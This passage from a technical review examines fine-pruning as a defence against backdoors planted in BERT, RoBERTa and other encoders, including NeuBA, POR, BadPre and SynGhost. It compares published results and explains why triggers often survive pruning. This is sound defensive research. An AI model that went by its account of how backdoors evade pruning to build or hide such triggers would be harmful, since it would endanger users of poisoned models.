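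Liu and colleagues' rule for when to stop pruning needs only clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues look for the pruning ratio that best resists NeuBA while preserving performance on each dataset, but a defender without the triggers could not measure that resistance. Zhu and colleagues fix the number of neurons to prune in advance, as a platform with no task to test on would have to. However, their aggressive setting removes half of the neurons from the POR and BadPre encoders and two thirds from the NeuBA encoder, and a platform would not know which attack it was facing, so it could not adjust the amount this way. Zhang and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' results may therefore be better than a real defender would get with the same method.

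### A five-neuron example

Even with these choices settled, a dormancy score can pick the wrong neurons. Suppose a layer has five neurons with the invented activations below.

| Neuron | Responds to | On clean text | When the trigger is added | Dormancy score | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sentence structure | 1.2 always | No change | 1.20 | 5th |
| B | Words of opinion | 1.3 on half of texts, −0.1 on the rest | No change | 0.60 | 3rd |
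| C | The trigger | −0.1 always | 4.0 | −0.10 | 1st |
| D | Punctuation and the trigger | 0.9 always | 3.5 | 0.90 | 4th |
| E | Maritime law | 3.0 on one text in 200, −0.05 on the rest | No change | −0.03 | 2nd |

A defender who removes two neurons deletes C, as intended, but also E. Deleting E does nothing against the backdoor, and the defender may not notice the loss, since it affects only one clean text in 200. The loss would hurt a later user who wants to classify shipping contracts.

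Neuron D survives the pruning. Suppose that C and D push the output in the attacker's direction with equal weight. Before pruning, the trigger raised their combined activation from 0.8 to 7.5, an increase of 6.7. With C gone, it raises only D, from 0.9 to 3.5. That is an increase of 2.6, so 39 per cent of the original push remains, which may or may not be enough to change the label. To prune D as well, the defender would first have to prune B, which a sentiment classifier needs.

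D does not require a pruning-aware attacker. Ordinary training might produce such a neuron by chance, because neither the NeuBA loss nor the POR loss rewards keeping the backdoor in idle neurons. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires, or can work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Zhu and colleagues also object to fine-pruning on the grounds that the least active neurons may not be the ones behind the backdoor.

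### Rarely active neurons in ordinary transformers

Neuron E is invented, but rarely active neurons are normal in transformers without backdoors. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that the average input activates about 3 per cent of T5-Base's intermediate neurons. Over 409,600 token readings, about 93.5 per cent of the neurons in the first encoder layer were active less than a tenth of the time. Even the least active one fired on about 0.001 per cent of readings, or roughly four times. In 20,000 readings, one per book passage, such a neuron would fire 0.2 times on average, so it would most likely look unused.

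Low activity therefore does not show that a neuron can be removed without harming the model. *MoEfication* reports that 90 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in a fine-tuned T5-Large, and that the models in the study kept over 95 per cent of their performance while using 10 to 30 per cent of their feed-forward parameters on each input. But the method selects neurons separately for each input and deletes none of them. The case for fine-pruning depends on neurons that are unused on all texts, and a network can have few of these even if many of its neurons are unused on any one text.

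Some transformers also seem to have plenty of spare capacity. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT models and found that, in some layers of the largest one, over 70 per cent of neurons never activated. They acknowledge that these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. T5 had no dead neurons on a much smaller sample, which suggests that the amount of spare capacity depends heavily on the model. The dead neurons in OPT were all in the first half of the network, so pruning the same share of every layer would have removed working neurons from the second half.

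Voita and colleagues also found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that detect particular tokens. One fires for "weather" and its variants, and another for "school". A detector for a rare word is almost always inactive on clean text, just like a trigger detector, so the dormancy score can't distinguish the two.

Work on rare words suggests that deleting such neurons can harm the model. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) removed neurons from the Pythia language models and found that a small group becomes especially influential on rare words during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses a similar test but excludes the very rarest tokens because they behave inconsistently. Both measure a neuron's effect on predictions rather than how often it is active, and an influential neuron need not have a low dormancy score. Jing Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2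 XL and Pythia need additional neurons for rare words that they don't need for common ones, and that these additional neurons are scattered rather than grouped together. If BERT is similar, a defender could not protect them by exempting one block of neurons from pruning.

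## Pruning a model that has already been fine-tuned

A user with a finished classifier and clean examples from its task is in the best position to try fine-pruning. Two groups tested this approach on BERT in the same year, each against its own attack. Zhang and colleagues, who built NeuBA, called pruning a promising direction, while Shen and colleagues, who built POR, called it ineffective. The two groups pruned different units, used different measures of success and treated the pruned model differently afterwards.

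### NeuBA after pruning and a second fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from a BERT model carrying NeuBA's six triggers. They then removed the most dormant output units from the attention and feed-forward sublayers and fine-tuned each classifier again. For each label, they report the attack success rate (ASR) of the most successful trigger.

On SST-2, the film-review task, pruning cut the ASR from 100.0 to 8.7 per cent for one label and from 93.0 to 12.5 per cent for the other, while accuracy fell from 93.2 to 92.0 per cent. Ordinary errors would account for about 8 points of the remaining ASR, so pruning must have removed most of the attack. On the Enron spam set the ASR fell further, from 99.2 to 2.1 per cent and from 92.5 to 2.0 per cent, while F1, a score that balances missed spam against false alarms, went from 98.7 to 98.6.

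OLID, the set of offensive posts, was the exception, with an ASR of 44.6 per cent remaining for one label. Part of that is probably ordinary error. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured an ASR of 30.9 per cent on OLID for a BERT with no backdoor. If Zhang and colleagues' classifier made similar mistakes, the backdoor accounted for perhaps 14 points of the 44.6. This estimate is rough because error rates can differ between the two labels.

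These results compare the original classifier with the one that had been pruned and then fine-tuned again, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from pruning. More fine-tuning alone would probably have done little, since extra passes over the same data barely weakened POR after the first few. Fine-tuning may do more to a pruned network, however. The network makes more mistakes at first, so training changes the remaining weights more, and some of those changes could overwrite parts of the backdoor that pruning missed. Measuring the ASR between the two steps would help separate their effects.

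In the journal version of their paper, published in March 2023, Zhang and colleagues still describe pruning as promising and attribute its success to the removal of "backdoored neurons". Their results support the claim that pruning is promising better than they support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose which units to prune because they were dormant on clean text, and a drop in ASR doesn't prove that those units carried the backdoor.

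### POR and SynGhost under heavier and heavier pruning

Shen and colleagues removed intermediate neurons in stages, starting with those least active on clean text. At each stage they measured accuracy and E, the number of times they had to insert a trigger to change the label. E stayed the same for most triggers until 30 per cent of the neurons had been removed, by which point accuracy had fallen from 98.35 to 89.45 per cent. Further pruning made both the triggers and the classifier much less effective. At 50 per cent, accuracy was 65 per cent and two triggers, "serendipity" and "Descartes", still worked.

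Shen and colleagues don't name the task. It was probably not the Amazon reviews they used for most of their other analyses, because their models reached only 94 to 95 per cent on those. They also don't mention fine-tuning the classifier again after pruning, although they call the procedure fine-pruning.

In their results, accuracy fell before the attack weakened, the reverse of the order Liu and colleagues described for image classifiers. The neurons least active on clean text evidently mattered more to the task than to the backdoor.

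*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on a different kind of task-agnostic backdoor, whose triggers are sentence structures rather than words. In one example, the classifier labels a negative film review as positive when the attacker rewrites it as an "if … then" sentence. The attacker trains the encoder on text rewritten with five such templates, pulling together the output vectors of sentences that share a template and pushing apart those that don't. This training determines the target vectors, whereas a NeuBA or POR attacker fixes them in advance.

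Like Shen and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues pruned the neurons at GELU in each layer, in order of their activation on clean samples. The attack stayed effective until they had removed 35 per cent of the neurons on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, and 45 per cent on OffensEval, a dataset of offensive posts. They judged performance on the task unacceptable once half the neurons were gone. They too mention no further fine-tuning.

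A dormancy score should be especially bad at finding this backdoor, because conditional clauses are common in ordinary English and a neuron that responds to them will be active on clean text. Yet SynGhost broke down at a similar level of pruning to POR, whose triggers include rare words. One explanation is that these percentages mostly reflect how much pruning BERT can take before it stops working in general, and the backdoor fails with it.

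Rewriting a sentence can also change a model's prediction even when the model has no backdoor. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the clean model had an ASR of 25.0 per cent on OffensEval and 42.2 per cent on SST-2. Calling a syntactic trigger "effective" is therefore a weaker claim than saying the same of a symbol such as "≈", which should hardly affect a clean model.

| | NeuBA | POR | SynGhost |
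|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rare symbols | Words and names | Sentence structures |
| Unit pruned | Output units of attention and feed-forward sublayers | Intermediate neurons | Intermediate neurons |
| Amount | One ratio per dataset, chosen from 10 to 60% | Increased in stages | Increased in stages |
| Fine-tuning after pruning | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Measure of attack | ASR for each label | E | ASR |
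| Effect on attack | SST-2: 100.0 and 93.0% to 8.7 and 12.5% | Most triggers unchanged up to 30% | Effective up to 35% (IMDB) or 45% (OffensEval) |
| Effect on accuracy | SST-2: 93.2 to 92.0% | 98.35 to 89.45% at 30%; 65% at half | Unacceptable at half |

### The same defence against both attacks

The NeuBA and POR experiments differ in too many ways for their results alone to explain the disagreement. In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed one difference by applying the same fine-pruning baseline to both attacks, in BERT, on nine tasks. They tested two versions of POR. In POR-1, the target vectors change from all −1 to all +1 one block of coordinates at a time. In POR-2, each block is independently +1 or −1. The table gives the ASR (%) before and after pruning, with a clean BERT for comparison.

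| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 | 75.9 → 14.6 | 100.0 → 48.0 | 99.6 → 59.9 |
| IMDB | 9.3 | 11.2 → 9.1 | 99.5 → 54.1 | 99.7 → 24.6 |
| OLID | 30.9 | 87.9 → 55.5 | 100.0 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 98.7 |
| Twitter | 7.4 | 26.9 → 8.2 | 98.3 → 27.1 | 99.7 → 24.6 |
| Enron | 0.4 | 31.5 → 3.7 | 58.6 → 49.9 | 35.4 → 15.5 |
| Ling-Spam | 4.1 | 40.9 → 7.9 | 98.5 → 3.4 | 98.1 → 5.8 |
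| SST-5 | 25.3 | 74.5 → 35.0 | 100.0 → 78.6 | 100.0 → 73.8 |
| AG News | 5.6 | 34.8 → 13.6 | 78.0 → 64.1 | 91.4 → 72.6 |
| Yelp | 12.1 | 23.8 → 11.6 | 80.1 → 62.1 | 95.4 → 35.0 |
| Average | 11.5 | 45.2 → 17.7 | 90.3 → 54.0 | 91.0 → 45.6 |

Pruning clearly worked better against NeuBA than against POR. It removed about 82 per cent of NeuBA's average excess ASR over the clean model, but only 46 per cent of POR-1's and 57 per cent of POR-2's. NeuBA was also much weaker before pruning, and barely worked on IMDB, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. On the three tasks where NeuBA's ASR started above 70 per cent (SST-2, OLID and SST-5), pruning cut it by 32 to 61 points, compared with 1 to 52 points for the two versions of POR. NeuBA's ASR fell further than that of either version of POR on all three tasks.

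Other comparisons also show POR to be the stronger attack. When Shen and colleagues used their method to plant NeuBA's six symbols, the average ASR was 78.3 per cent, against 31 to 36 per cent for three NeuBA encoders. Cheng and colleagues found that POR's average ASR reached 80 per cent on 11 of 17 tasks, and NeuBA's on only 3. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to remove much of NeuBA's effect before any defence is applied, so pruning may have less of the backdoor left to remove.

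But the re-test also found that pruning helped against POR on some tasks, so "ineffective" is too broad a verdict. On Ling-Spam, a set of spam and ordinary messages from a mailing list, pruning lowered the ASR of both versions of POR to about the level of a clean model. On SST-2 it cut POR-1's ASR by about half. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points in the 27 combinations of attack and task, a much smaller loss than Shen and colleagues reported, and in several it rose slightly.

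On OLID, by contrast, the same defence barely affected POR. Text length doesn't seem to explain the difference, although a single trigger has more words to compete with in a long message. In Shen and colleagues' data, Ling-Spam texts average 884 words and posts in the offensive-language set average 38. But their Twitter texts average only 37 words, and the Twitter results fell steeply in the re-test. Enron messages average 327 words, yet POR-1 lost only 9 points there. Some property of the fine-tuned classifier, such as how far the target vector lies from the boundary between labels, may matter more, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

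After pruning, the two versions of POR differ by about 30 points on IMDB and by 27 on Yelp. Either the choice of target vectors affects how well pruning works, or the results vary a lot between trained models. If the results vary that much, a single test on one dataset, like Shen and colleagues', could easily support either side of the argument.

### How much accuracy comes back

In the re-test, pruning lowered POR-2's score on SST-2 by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Shen and colleagues saw a drop of 8.9 points after removing 30 per cent of neurons. They may have pruned more, or used a task that was more sensitive to pruning. Another likely cause is that they did not fine-tune the model a second time.

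*DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents an attack on vision transformers, gives an idea of how large that effect can be, because it reports accuracy at each stage of fine-pruning. Removing 644 of the 18,432 hidden neurons in the feed-forward layers, or 3.5 per cent, reduced accuracy from 78.88 to 74.36 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to 79.55 per cent, slightly above its original level. Measuring accuracy only before fine-tuning would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the defence reduces it.

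The attack survived, with success rates of 92.5 and 100 per cent in two of the tests. This is weak evidence about NeuBA or POR, because the attacker in *DF-LoGiT* writes the backdoor directly into the weights, using neurons that are not dormant on clean images and so will never be identified by a low dormancy score. The recovery in accuracy is more likely to carry over to BERT, since it depends on the clean task and not on how the attacker built the backdoor.

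If BERT recovers in a similar way, much of Shen and colleagues' objection about accuracy no longer applies. Their other finding is harder to dismiss, because most triggers still needed the same number of insertions to work after nearly a third of the neurons were pruned, and good accuracy on clean text wouldn't change that. A second fine-tuning might also have weakened the triggers, but it would have had to do so without any examples containing them.

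*Merge Hijacking* (2025) shows a similar failure in larger language models. The attacker supplies a backdoored model that someone else merges with other models by combining their weights. The defenders reversed the usual order, first fine-tuning the merged model on 100 clean examples from each of three datasets and then pruning all layers at a ratio of 0.2. The ASR did not fall, while performance on MRPC, the paraphrase task, dropped by 3.2 per cent. The model was not fine-tuned again after pruning to recover that loss. According to the paper, the backdoor survived because the attacker had scaled up the weight changes that carry it, so the failure may not apply to an encoder backdoored by ordinary training.

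### What the unit and the measure might explain

Zhang and colleagues removed output units from attention sublayers, which could interfere directly with the trigger's only route to the [CLS] position. Shen and colleagues pruned only intermediate neurons, which are inside the feed-forward sublayers, and left every attention weight in place, even though they identify manipulated attention scores as the leading factor in POR's success. The choice of unit is therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement. But none of these experiments pruned both kinds of unit in the same backdoored model, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison varies the attack, so it can't show how much the unit matters.

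The choice of measure could also make the same damage look large or small. Suppose that every text initially needs one trigger to change its label, and that after pruning half of the texts need two. The average E rises only from 1 to 1.5, which still looks like a working attack, but ASR measured with one trigger per text would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. E is more realistic for an attacker who can insert a second trigger, since that attacker loses little, while ASR is better for one who has to keep the text inconspicuous.

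This can't explain why E stayed the same for most triggers up to 30 per cent. If the number of insertions stays the same for nearly every text, a test with a fixed number of insertions should give roughly the same result. The measure matters more beyond that point, when the triggers begin to weaken.

Both ASR and E are also hard to interpret in a badly damaged classifier. Ordinary errors inflate ASR. E avoids this by starting from the label the model predicts, but an unstable classifier may change its prediction after almost any insertion. When accuracy is 65 per cent, a low E for "serendipity" could mean that the backdoor survived or that the classifier is unstable. Inserting an equally rare word that is not a trigger would help to distinguish between these explanations.

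To test the disagreement directly, one could fine-tune one NeuBA encoder and one POR encoder on the same tasks, prune each kind of unit over the same range of ratios, and measure ASR, E and accuracy before and after further training. Of these differences, only the type of attack has been tested in a controlled comparison so far. The missing fine-tuning probably explains part of the accuracy loss, but we can only guess at the effects of unit and measure.

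### Choosing the ratio without knowing the trigger

Zhang and colleagues needed the triggers to choose a pruning ratio between 10 and 60 per cent for each dataset, but a user who had the triggers could filter them out of the input instead. Picking the best of several ratios also tends to overstate how well the defence works, because the ASR varies by chance between training runs and the lowest value may be partly due to luck.

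Pruning at the selected ratios lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on SST-2 and F1 by 0.1 points on Enron, which many people would accept. A user could therefore have chosen the same ratios, but would have had no particular reason to choose them over smaller ones that left the backdoor working.

The usual alternative is to limit the loss of accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did at 4 per cent. In Shen and colleagues' results, accuracy had already dropped by 8.9 points at 30 per cent pruning, so this rule would almost certainly stop the pruning while most triggers were still at full strength. The user would have lost up to 4 points of accuracy and weakened few of the triggers.

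Researchers still use rules of this kind. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026) compares its repair method with a version of fine-pruning that selects the largest pruning ratio between 10 and 95 per cent that keeps performance on clean data no more than 2.5 per cent below the baseline. This version prunes the adapter, a small module added to the main model, and then trains it for two epochs on 1,000 clean samples. A real defender could do the same, because no step uses the trigger.

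However, this rule checks performance before the final training, so it can stop pruning much too soon. The defender in the *DF-LoGiT* experiment had to stop after removing 3.5 per cent of neurons, although fine-tuning then restored more accuracy than pruning had removed. A user could avoid this by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model at each pruning ratio and applying the limit to the results. Searching from 10 to 60 per cent in steps of ten would take six runs, which is practical for a BERT classifier.

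Even then, clean accuracy does not show whether the backdoor is gone. In Zhao and colleagues' results, pruning changed POR-1's clean accuracy by −1.3 points on OLID and +0.4 on Ling-Spam, which shows only that the classifier still works. After pruning, the attack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time on OLID and 3.4 per cent on Ling-Spam.

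## Pruning an encoder before its task is known

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested fine-pruning as a platform would have to use it, before anyone has chosen a task for the encoder. They scored the neurons on passages from books, pruned the encoder and then fine-tuned it on SST-2, HSOL and AG News.

The experiments used four encoders released by the attacks' inventors: three BERT-base models with POR, BadPre and NeuBA backdoors, and a RoBERTa-base model with a NeuBA backdoor. Each encoder was fine-tuned for three epochs directly after pruning, so it could recover from the pruning damage only while learning its new task.

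The table compares three amounts of pruning: all the intermediate neurons in the last layer, the least active third of those in the whole encoder, and the least active half or two thirds. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then maximum ASR, both in per cent.

| Encoder | Neurons removed | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | None | 91.87 / 100.0 | 95.63 / 99.92 | 91.16 / 97.39 |
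| | Last layer | 91.43 / 100.0 | 95.51 / 100.0 | 91.32 / 98.00 |
| | A third | 90.44 / 98.03 | 95.59 / 7.38 | 90.57 / 7.14 |
| | Half | 90.17 / 63.60 | 95.51 / 5.93 | 90.46 / 6.72 |
| BadPre, BERT | None | 91.54 / 99.34 | 95.51 / 99.04 | 91.20 / 98.84 |
| | Last layer | 91.76 / 22.00 | 95.15 / 83.32 | 91.46 / 47.96 |
| | A third | 89.40 / 49.61 | 94.99 / 12.51 | 90.50 / 49.19 |
| | Half | 89.02 / 19.58 | 95.39 / 5.45 | 90.42 / 4.74 |
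| NeuBA, BERT | None | 92.20 / 100.0 | 95.51 / 100.0 | 91.59 / 99.63 |
| | Last layer | 91.98 / 100.0 | 95.67 / 100.0 | 91.57 / 98.70 |
| | A third | 90.77 / 100.0 | 95.55 / 88.29 | 90.99 / 70.65 |
| | Two thirds | 88.91 / 65.90 | 95.43 / 7.54 | 90.12 / 7.81 |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | None | 94.73 / 100.0 | 95.07 / 100.0 | 91.30 / 100.0 |
| | Last layer | 94.23 / 100.0 | 95.51 / 100.0 | 91.05 / 100.0 |
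| | A third | 92.42 / 100.0 | 95.11 / 100.0 | 90.71 / 100.0 |
| | Two thirds | 89.73 / 73.46 | 95.43 / 27.91 | 89.91 / 98.23 |

The heaviest pruning nearly eliminated the BERT backdoors on HSOL and AG News. Maximum ASR fell to between 4.7 and 7.8 per cent, about what ordinary classification errors would produce, and accuracy dropped by no more than 1.5 points. But on SST-2, the most effective trigger still worked 63.6 per cent of the time for POR and 65.9 per cent for NeuBA. Ordinary errors probably account for only about 10 points of each figure.

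Most triggers did worse than these maximums. After Zhu and colleagues removed half of the POR encoder's neurons, its five triggers averaged 32.5 per cent on SST-2, so the four weaker ones averaged about 25. The gap was even wider for RoBERTa on AG News, where the triggers averaged 38.0 per cent but one still worked 98.2 per cent of the time. In that case, pruning would barely hinder an attacker who can try every trigger.

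That RoBERTa result may partly reflect a small training set. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,106 AG News examples, about a tenth of the 108,000 that Cheng and colleagues used. More fine-tuning data can weaken a backdoor. But many users have only a few thousand labelled examples, so the smaller set is a realistic test.

Pruning a finished classifier worked much better on SST-2 in the NeuBA paper. It reduced the maximum ASR to 12.5 per cent, with little more than a third of the loss in accuracy. Choosing neurons with examples from the task may have helped, but the two research teams also removed different units, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the timing matters.

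### Why one task cannot clear an encoder

With a third of its neurons pruned, the POR encoder looked clean on HSOL and AG News, where the best trigger succeeded about 7 per cent of the time. On SST-2, the best trigger succeeded 98 per cent of the time. All three tests used the same pruned encoder and differed only in the fine-tuning.

A two-label classifier shows how this can happen. Let h be the [CLS] vector of a clean text, w the difference between the two rows of the classifier's weight matrix, and b the difference between their biases. The classifier picks the first label when this margin is positive:

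m = w·h + b

If the trigger shifts the [CLS] vector by d, the margin changes from m to m + w·d. Suppose pruning changes w·d from −10 to −3. This reduces the trigger's effect on the margin by 70 per cent for every text, but a text with an original margin of 2 still gets the wrong label, while one with an original margin of 5 now keeps the right one.

Fine-tuning sets w and b, so the same leftover shift can be harmless in one classifier and determine the label in another. It also changes the encoder, so d may differ between tasks. A low ASR on one task therefore means only that the leftover shift is too small or in the wrong direction to change many labels on that task. Zhu and colleagues did not measure margins or shifts, so it is unclear whether a difference in margins or in shifts made SST-2 so much more vulnerable.

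SST-2 is not always the hardest test. In the heavily pruned RoBERTa, the best trigger did better on AG News (98.2 per cent) than on SST-2 (73.5 per cent). Zhao and colleagues' results for POR-1 on Ling-Spam and OLID show a similar split. A platform therefore could not test an encoder on one difficult task and assume that, if it passes, it is safe for all others.

The choice of test tasks also affects how effective a defence seems. If Zhu and colleagues had tested only on HSOL and AG News, the heaviest pruning would have appeared to remove the backdoors from all three BERT encoders.

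### Removing a whole layer of neurons

Deleting every intermediate neuron in layer 12 never lowered accuracy by more than half a point in the 12 combinations of encoder and task, and it raised accuracy slightly in five. The residual connection still carries the earlier layers' output past the deleted neurons, and fine-tuning can adapt the rest of the encoder to their absence.

Research on making BERT smaller also suggests that late feed-forward neurons are fairly expendable. In *Gradient-Free Structured Pruning with Unlabeled Data*, Nova, Dai and Schuurmans (2023) ranked feed-forward neurons across all layers of fine-tuned BERT classifiers and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Their method removed the most neurons from the last three layers, more than half of those in the first two, and fewer of those in the middle layers.

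Deleting the last layer's neurons barely weakened the POR and NeuBA attacks. The maximum ASR stayed at 98 per cent or higher in all nine cases. These backdoors evidently don't depend on the last feed-forward sublayer, either because the earlier layers have already produced most of the shift or because the last attention sublayer can supply the rest.

The results for BadPre were different. On SST-2, deleting the last layer's 3,072 neurons cut the maximum ASR from 99.3 to 22.0 per cent, and accuracy rose slightly. Deleting the 12,288 least active neurons throughout the encoder left the ASR at 49.6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing half of all neurons, six times as many as the last layer holds, brought the ASR to 19.6 per cent, only slightly lower than deleting the last layer's neurons did.

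This is good evidence that activity on clean text poorly predicts which neurons matter to a backdoor. The last layer presumably contains some neurons that help BadPre on SST-2 but are too active on the book passages to be in the lowest third. BadPre also plants its backdoor through word prediction instead of a target vector. Word prediction uses the final layer's output, so this training may have put more of the disruption there, but nobody has tested that.

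BadPre's average and maximum ASR on SST-2 were within 1.5 points of each other at every amount of pruning, so the result does not come from one unusually weak or strong trigger. Chance in fine-tuning could still have contributed, since Zhu and colleagues report no spread for their main results. Fine-tuning might also have revived some of the deleted neurons. *Poison-then-Hide* prevents this in an image encoder by attaching a fixed gate to each pruned channel.

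The last layer is not a good target for BadPre in general, either. On HSOL, deleting it left the maximum ASR at 83.3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent after deleting the least active third. On AG News, the two approaches were about equal. Zhu and colleagues did not try combining them.

### Image encoders and search

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three image models: VGG, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer; and the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. All three carried NeuBA or an adaptation of it, and the trigger was a small patch in the picture. The clean data were 50,000 ImageNet pictures for VGG and ViT and 10,000 captioned COCO pictures for CLIP. The table shows the effect of the heaviest pruning. Before pruning, the maximum ASR was above 99 per cent in every case.

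| Task | VGG accuracy | VGG max. ASR | ViT accuracy | ViT max. ASR | CLIP accuracy | CLIP max. ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting waste | 91.56 → 88.70 | 20.95 | 93.71 → 91.68 | 99.14 | 94.11 → 92.40 | 16.91 |
| Cats and dogs | 95.92 → 88.16 | 37.76 | 95.76 → 89.48 | 100.0 | 97.92 → 93.96 | 28.32 |
| Two traffic signs | 99.79 → 99.79 | 3.48 | 99.79 → 99.29 | 58.33 | 99.93 → 97.45 | 7.10 |
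| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 90.71 → 84.21 | 24.61 | 95.58 → 89.51 | 74.93 | 96.07 → 92.67 | 11.24 |

Pruning removed most of the backdoor from CLIP and VGG but failed against ViT. On the cats-and-dogs task, ViT lost 6.3 points of accuracy, and the best trigger still worked every time. RECIPE also left ViT with a maximum attack success rate of 68 per cent on waste sorting, so this backdoor seems hard to remove with other methods too.

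CLIP could have been easier to clean because its backdoor was weaker or because it lost more neurons, so these results don't show that only transformers resist pruning. Zhu and colleagues planted the CLIP backdoor themselves and used different clean pictures for it, and the paper doesn't give the share of neurons removed from any of the image models. The amount of pruning clearly mattered, since a lighter version left CLIP's maximum ASR at 87.4 per cent on waste sorting and 50.3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

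The image tasks also showed performance losses that the text tasks did not. VGG lost 7.8 points on cats and dogs and 6.5 on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such heavy pruning is a poor choice for a platform, whose users will apply the encoder to many tasks. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) likewise found that heavy pruning of ResNet-18, another image network, weakened both the model and its backdoor.

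*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests a different kind of pruning on E5, a text encoder that search systems use to find relevant documents. The backdoor makes E5 return worse documents when the query contains a trigger. The defenders pruned 30 per cent of the model by weight magnitude and then fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean samples. A question-answering system then used the retrieved documents to answer HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its F1 score had barely changed, going from 25.6 to 25.5 on triggered queries and from 54.0 to 54.2 on clean ones.

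This backdoor targets retrieval rather than any later task, and small weights are not the same as dormant neurons. Still, the experiment shows that a text encoder can keep both its ordinary abilities and its backdoor through substantial pruning and long retraining.

### The cost of pruning a clean encoder

Most encoders on a platform are presumably clean, and pruning those can reduce accuracy without removing any backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for the two lighter amounts of pruning.

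| Clean encoder | Neurons removed | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 91.82 | 95.35 | 91.96 |
| | Last layer | 91.60 | 95.35 | 92.04 |
| | A third | 91.05 | 95.07 | 90.86 |
| RoBERTa | None | 94.73 | 95.23 | 90.82 |
| | Last layer | 94.67 | 95.15 | 91.00 |
| | A third | 92.97 | 95.15 | 90.54 |

Removing a third of the neurons lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by 1.8 points. This raised the error rate from 5.3 to 7.0 per cent, so the classifier made a third more mistakes. The platform would also have gained very little security, because the same pruning left the maximum ASR of the backdoored RoBERTa at 100 per cent on all three tasks.

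Zhu and colleagues did not test the heaviest pruning on clean encoders, although it was the only version that did much against NeuBA. The backdoored RoBERTa, which had the same SST-2 accuracy as the clean one before pruning (94.73 per cent), lost 5 points when two thirds of its neurons were removed. A clean RoBERTa might lose a similar amount, which would nearly double its error rate.

Accuracy can also understate how much a model has changed. SST-2 has about 1,820 test sentences, so clean BERT's drop from 91.82 to 91.05 per cent is a net loss of about 14 correct answers. It may have changed its answer on many more sentences, with new correct answers offsetting some of the new mistakes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts such changes in a fine-tuned encoder. Removing 10 per cent of the encoder's feed-forward units changed 18.3 per cent of its decisions, and removing 25 per cent changed 35.5 per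 cent.

These changes are probably larger than a platform's users would see, because no training followed the removal. Counting changed decisions would still be a useful check for anyone replacing an encoder with a pruned version, since other software may depend on its individual answers.

### Comparison with pruning for compression

Engineers often prune BERT to make it faster or smaller rather than to remove a backdoor. They tend to test the pruned model on a wider range of tasks than the three Zhu and colleagues used, so their results help in judging what those three might miss.

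Nova and colleagues removed only intermediate neurons, which they chose using 2,000 unlabelled texts from each task. They pruned classifiers after fine-tuning and did not retrain them, but rescaled the outputs of the remaining neurons to make up for some of the loss. Their heaviest setting cut computation by 40 per cent. In each layer of BERT-base, the feed-forward matrices hold 4.7 million weights and the attention matrices 2.4 million, so the feed-forward sublayers account for at most about two thirds of the computation. A 40 per cent cut therefore requires removing at least 60 per cent of the intermediate neurons, which is close to the two thirds that Zhu and colleagues removed from the NeuBA encoders.

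Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, removed about 40 per cent of BERT-base's intermediate neurons and attention heads, which cut 25 to 27 per cent of all parameters. Removing half of the intermediate neurons alone would cut about as many (18,432 neurons × 1,537 parameters each, or 28.3 million). Wang then retrained each model for one epoch with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

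| Task | What the model must do | Nova and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge whether a review is positive | 93.57 → 91.11 | 87.39 → 85.89 |
| MRPC | Recognise paraphrases | 86.27 → 84.19 | 86.23 → 86.96 |
| QNLI | Tell whether a sentence answers a question | 91.41 → 87.79 | 77.10 → 77.90 |
| MNLI | Tell whether one sentence follows from another | 84.53 → 77.24 | 63.70 → 60.90 |
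| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Not tested | 0.559 → 0.396 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 88.48 → 81.29 | Not tested |

CoLA's score is a correlation, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

SST-2 scores fell by 2.5 points in Nova and colleagues' experiments and by 1.5 points in Wang's. Scores fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points in the BERT encoders that Zhu and colleagues pruned most heavily, so the first two losses were ordinary for this much pruning.

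Scores on other tasks fell far more. Nova and colleagues lost 7.3 points on MNLI and 7.2 on SQuAD, even though they summarise the loss as under 4 per cent on every task. Wang's CoLA score fell by 29 per cent despite the retraining. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast after removing half of the attention heads from RoBERTa-large. The best method kept 89.6 per cent accuracy on SST-2, but on RTE accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent with every method, which is close to chance. RTE is a small and difficult task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

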